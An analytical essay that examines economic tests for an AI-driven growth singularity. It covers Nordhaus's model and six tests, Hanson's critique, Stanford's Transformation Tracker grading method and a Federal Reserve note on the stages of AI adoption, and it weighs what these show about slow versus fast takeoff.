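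When σ is above 1, α approaches 1 and labour hardly limits output. Output is then proportional to A × K. Each machine produces more every year, so K grows faster each year at a fixed saving rate. Output growth therefore accelerates even though A improves at a constant rate.

In Nordhaus's example, the workforce is constant, A grows by 10 percent a year and σ is 1.25. The table applies these values to an economy in which capital initially receives 30 percent of income, loses 5 percent of its value a year and at first grows as fast as output. Only σ is different in the last two columns.

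| Year | Capital share, σ = 1.25 | Growth per year | Capital share, σ = 0.5 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 4% | 30% | 4% |
| 20 | 44% | 7% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 40 | 61% | 12% | under 1% | near 0 |
| 60 | 80% | 25% | under 1% | near 0 |
| 70 | 90% | 42% | under 1% | near 0 |

If σ were exactly 1, the capital share would stay at 30 percent and growth at about 4 percent. Nordhaus's own simulation resembles the 1.25 case. Growth passes 20 percent when the capital share passes 80 percent, and after about 70 years growth exceeds the range of his chart.

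Workers become richer in this model. By year 60 in the table, their share of income has fallen from 70 to 20 percent, but output has risen about 600-fold and wages about 170-fold. A fall in average wages would therefore be evidence against this kind of singularity.

The takeoff in the table is very slow by Christiano's test, because the first four-year doubling is complete around year 53 and the first one-year doubling doesn't begin until around year 78. Tests based on this model are designed to detect a change that builds up over decades.

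Nordhaus also asked whether consumers could speed up growth by spending more of their income on products that are getting cheaper fast. He calls this "cost euphoria", the reverse of Baumol's cost disease. It could raise growth only to the pace of the fastest-improving industry. In American data since 1929, products with falling relative prices have instead lost a little of their share of spending, which has lowered consumption growth by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year.

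### The six tests

| Quantity | Sign of a singularity | What Nordhaus found | His verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour | Above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rising | 1.0% a year in 2000–2014, far below its 1950s peak | Negative |
| Capital share | Rising | Up by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | Falling slightly | Negative |
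| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising | Rising slowly | Positive |
| Unmeasured productivity gains | Rising | No sign of them outside the computer industry | Negative |

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour matters most, because the argument fails if it is below 1. Nordhaus estimated it for American businesses from 1948 to 2014 and got 1.08 when he assumed that technology favoured neither capital nor labour, and 0.66 when he allowed for a steady bias towards one of them. A rising capital share can mean that machines replace people easily, or that technology increasingly favours capital for some other reason, and we cannot tell which from the data. Most of the estimates that Jones and Tonetti cite are below 1.

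All of these estimates describe machines that could do only part of a person's job, and the elasticity might rise as AI takes over more of it. Nordhaus also sees no reason for the elasticity to stay constant.

Nordhaus extrapolated the trends for the two positive tests. If the capital share kept rising at its pace since 2000, it would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to become that dominant. Software, research and other intellectual property rose from 2.8 percent of private capital in 1960 to 6.4 percent in 2012, but computers and other information equipment fell from 4.5 percent in 1990 to 3.7 percent in 2012.

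The capital share is also a crude measure. Nordhaus counts all income except employees' compensation, so his measure includes depreciation, interest and the earnings of the self-employed. For the economy as a whole, it also includes income from housing. He notes that some economists attribute much of the share's recent rise to housing or measurement error, and he treats his figures as an upper bound.

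The last test addresses the complaint that official statistics miss most of what Silicon Valley produces. If statisticians underestimate how much better computers have become, an airline that uses those computers will seem to produce more flights from the same inputs, and its measured total factor productivity will rise. Nordhaus looked for this effect in dozens of industries from 1987 to 2014. Only computer and electronics makers stood out, with productivity growth of about 8 percent a year, and he found no general acceleration elsewhere.

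This method cannot detect gains that go straight to consumers, whose purchases of information technology were about 2.5 percent of GDP. Nordhaus calculated that if statisticians understated productivity growth in those products by 10 percentage points a year, correcting the error would raise national growth by 0.025 points. But 2.5 percent of 10 points is 0.25 points, ten times his figure and a quarter of the productivity growth he measured. He regarded 10 points as an upper limit, so the true error is probably smaller, but not negligible.

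Other versions of the paper use slightly different tests. A forum summary, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, includes two that are not in the table: the price of capital should fall quickly, and wage growth should accelerate. Outside computing, capital prices have fallen slowly, and wage growth has slowed.

### Can gradual trends give warning of an abrupt change?

In *Failed Singularity Model*, the economist Robin Hanson took the results as a rejection of the model. By his reading, four of six predictions had the wrong sign, and the best estimates of the elasticity were below 1. The other two predictions implied that a singularity was at least a century away. Hanson did not rule out a singularity, since other economic models of one could exist, and he asked whether anyone could find a simple model that fitted the data better.

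Like the draft, the journal version, Nordhaus (2021), concludes that the singularity is not near. Nordhaus adds in the introduction that the tests "can give early warning signs". Some readers disagreed, including one who argued in a forum discussion, also titled *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, that if AI starts to improve itself only after crossing some threshold, the effect is "almost by definition invisible in present data".

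This objection is right about a fast takeoff but weaker for a slow one. In a slow takeoff, AI would already be replacing many workers, and the effect should appear in both productivity and the capital share.

Extending a trend is risky even for a slow takeoff. If AI took over work that earns 10 percent of national income, and the savings went to owners of AI, capital's share of income would rise by 10 percentage points. That rise would take about 21 years at the pace Nordhaus measured. AI companies and their customers might bring it about in five, with no sign of it in the earlier trend.

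Nordhaus recognised that AI could break with the past. For example, an airline that cuts the number of pilots in a cockpit from two to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the limit on output per pilot. He also considered the argument that machines will never catch up because people will keep inventing new tasks for themselves. He answered that superintelligent machines would automate tasks faster than people could invent them. However, his tests use data from before any machine could do this.

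The weight Nordhaus's results deserve also depends on what they are compared with. Participants in the *Link post* discussion contrasted them with David Roodman's model, which fits a curve to the long-run history of output without a detailed theory of production. One participant thought that periods of slow growth tend to persist, so the sluggish decades before 2021 should delay any explosion by at least 20 to 40 years compared with Roodman's projection. On economic grounds alone, they put the chance of a singularity by 2100 at probably below half, but still thought there was a meaningful chance of one soon. That seems a more reasonable use of Nordhaus's evidence than a firm date a century away.

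### Stanford's twelve indicators

In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab began publishing an updated set of tests. The lab called it the Takeoff Tracker in its first research note and later renamed it the Transformation Tracker. The lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) defines the transformation as a change at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution in a vastly shorter time. Erik Brynjolfsson directs the lab, and the economist Phil Trammell works on the theory behind the tracker.

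The tracker keeps Nordhaus's tests on productivity growth, the capital share and information capital. It drops the elasticity because nobody can produce timely and consistent estimates of it. It drops unmeasured productivity because standard accounts omit it by definition, although the lab plans to add its own measure.

The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because its direction is ambiguous. In the economy in the first table, the ratio falls by about two-thirds by year 60 if one values capital at what it cost to make, but rises more than a hundredfold if one adjusts for how much more each machine can do. Official statistics adjust only partly for quality, so a takeoff could push the published ratio either way.

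The table gives the grades of 1 July 2026. The possible grades are contradictory, neutral, mild and strong evidence.

| Indicator | Grade |
|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild |
| Capital share | Strong |
| Capital share of electronics, through the supply chain | Neutral |
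| Highest such share in any industry | Neutral |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and research capital | Mild |
| Software and research as a share of business capital | Strong |
| Growth of energy use | Neutral |
| Growth of electricity generation | Mild |

Two indicators are rated strong, four mild, six neutral and none contradictory. Only the rating for the real interest rate has changed since the launch version, from neutral to mild. Real yields rose further by September, for reasons that may have little to do with AI. In both versions the lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation, and Trammell comments that there is still little sign of rapid automation in economy-wide data.

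Nordhaus wrote in 2017 that interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated, while the lab counts a rise in rates as evidence of transformation. His own equations support the lab's view, because the return on each unit of capital increases with A.

The supply-chain measures are the most original part of the tracker. Suppose a customer pays a dollar for an electronic device. The manufacturer pays 30 cents to its workers, keeps 20 cents for its owners and spends 50 cents on parts. The parts makers pay 20 cents to their workers and keep 30 cents for their owners. Owners of capital receive 50 cents in total, so the supply-chain capital share is 50 percent, although the manufacturer's own capital share is 40 percent.

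If this share reached 100 percent for the machines that make machines, they could reproduce without human work, and a shortage of workers could no longer limit their growth. The share is therefore much more closely tied to the mechanism of explosive growth than the national capital share, which can rise because of housing. In electronics it has been flat or slightly falling, and the highest share in any industry is below a peak from earlier this century. But the share can also rise without any automation, as when a chip maker with few competitors raises its prices and its owners receive a larger part of each sale.

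### How the tracker assigns grades

The lab first converts each share s to its logit, ln(s / (1 − s)), so that it can vary without limit, as growth rates do. For the capital share, the logit is the logarithm of the ratio in Nordhaus's formula.

Next, the lab fits a straight trend to each indicator's history, usually from 1997 to 2019, and allows deviations from the trend to persist for a while, as they do in a boom or slump. To account for uncertainty about the trend, it simulates many artificial histories from this model and fits a new trend to each. From each new fit, it simulates the years after 2019 as fluctuations around the trend's 2010 value, as if the trend had stopped that year.

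Finally, it compares the indicator's average over the latest year with the simulated averages. A value at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence, one from the 80th percentile up to the 95th as mild evidence, and anything higher as strong evidence. "Strong" therefore means the indicator is higher than it would be 95 percent of the time if its trend had ended in 2010 and nothing else had changed.

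This greatly affects indicators that were already rising. Suppose a share rises by 0.3 points a year and usually stays within about a point of its trend. By 2020 it would be 3 points above its 2010 value, enough to be graded "strong" two years before ChatGPT appeared. If the lab had extended the trend instead, the same figure would be graded "neutral".

The lab made this choice deliberately, to count a lasting rise as evidence without rewarding an indicator that has merely stopped falling. The choice is defensible because in Nordhaus's model a long rise in the capital share comes before explosive growth. But the lab describes both of its strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends, which began well before modern AI and are about as likely under gradual diffusion as before a takeoff.

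One of the mild grades has a similar problem. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, information equipment's share of business equipment fell from 2000 to 2015 and has since returned to its level of the early 2000s. The share was last that high around the end of the telecoms boom, which did not lead to a takeoff.

### How surprising are six grades out of twelve?

Even if the lab's no-change model is correct, an indicator has a 20 percent chance of reaching the 80th percentile. Among twelve indicators, about 2.4 should therefore be mild or strong by chance, and another 2.4 contradictory. In the July reading, six are mild or strong and none are contradictory.

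If the twelve indicators were independent, six or more would reach mild or above only about 2 percent of the time. They are clearly not independent, because output and productivity rise together in a boom, electricity is part of energy use, and software appears in two of the ratios. If they behaved like four groups of three, with the indicators in each group always moving together, six or more would reach mild or above about 18 percent of the time. The true figure is probably between 2 and 18 percent. Even a low figure would show only that some trends have continued or changed since 2010, not that AI changed them.

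Counting grades also ignores that some indicators are more informative than others. A takeoff would change growth most, and all three measures of growth are neutral. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neutral grade for output growth has a 60 percent chance under gradual diffusion and a 5 percent chance if a slow takeoff is well under way. That grade favours gradual diffusion by 12 to 1. A strong grade for the capital share might have a 60 percent chance under gradual diffusion and a 90 percent chance in a slow takeoff, which favours the takeoff by only 1.5 to 1. Together the two grades still favour gradual diffusion by 8 to 1.

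If productivity growth has a baseline of 1.5 percent and its one-year average has a standard deviation of 1 point, growth of about 2.3 percent is graded as mild evidence and growth of 3.1 percent as strong. The computer surge of 1995 to 2004, at 2.8 percent a year, would have counted as mild evidence in an average year. Strong is the highest grade, so growth of 30 percent would get the same grade as 3.2 percent. The grades measure how unusual a figure is compared with the recent past, but a takeoff requires growth of a certain size, so a reader has to look at the figures themselves.

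### The Federal Reserve's sequence

Soto and colleagues' July 2026 note for the Federal Reserve instead arranges public data in the order in which general purpose technologies have usually affected the economy. Capabilities improve and costs fall first, then firms invest in the technology and adopt it, and productivity and employment change last.

For the first stage, they use METR's estimates of the longest task AI can complete half of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. They also track chip and memory prices. South Korean export prices are a useful guide to memory prices because two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make about 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the standard type of memory. The indicators for the second stage include data-centre construction, which comes before purchases of the computers that fill the buildings. For the third, they track productivity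 in industries with different exposure to AI, unemployment among people aged 20 to 24, and layoffs and job openings in the information sector.

In July 2026 they judged that the American economy was in a buildout phase. Capabilities, investment and adoption were all rising, but effects on work were limited to parts of the economy. They would take three developments as possible signs of a broader change: a widening productivity gap between industries, a lasting shift in the job market for workers exposed to AI, and productivity gains that accompany the investment.

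Stanford's tracker leaves out most of the first two stages because the lab considers leading indicators more speculative. Its investment measures cover the equipment and software that firms already own. The Federal Reserve note can therefore give earlier warning, but it has no thresholds, so two readers of the same charts could disagree about whether the economy had entered the last stage.

The sequence also helps test whether AI caused a rise in productivity. If productivity rises before firms adopt AI, as it did in 2023, AI is unlikely to be the main reason. The tracker grades each indicator separately, so it can't be used for this test. However, progress through the first two stages of the sequence does not imply that the last will follow, since the investment could be a bubble.

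### Slow takeoff, fast takeoff or neither

Both schemes are better at detecting a takeoff than at measuring its speed. The neutral grades for growth in July lower the probability that a slow takeoff is already under way. Like other ordinary growth figures, they barely change the odds of a fast takeoff versus gradual diffusion.

The capital share does not separate gradual diffusion from rapid automation either. Like AI companies' share prices, it could rise under gradual diffusion if AI replaced workers at only slightly lower cost. It could also stay flat during rapid automation. If σ is below 1, cheaper machines earn a smaller share of income for the tasks they already do, which can offset the share they gain by taking over new tasks. A takeoff through the weak-link tasks that Jones and Tonetti describe might therefore change the capital share little until late, even though the rising capital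 share is Nordhaus's clearest positive result.

The Federal Reserve's sequence is more informative about speed, because the time between stages differs from path to path. The sequence took decades with electric motors but might take only a few years in a slow takeoff. Soto and colleagues do not measure these intervals, but someone could by choosing a threshold for each stage in advance and recording when the data pass it.

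Even then, a long interval would be as ambiguous as a long delay in adoption. Stanford's monthly records could help once a takeoff had begun. In Nordhaus's example, the capital share rises from 30 to about 70 percent before output growth reaches 17 percent, so the grades would change one after another over decades. In a fast takeoff, most of them would change within about a year, but by then the takeoff's speed would already be clear from the growth figures.
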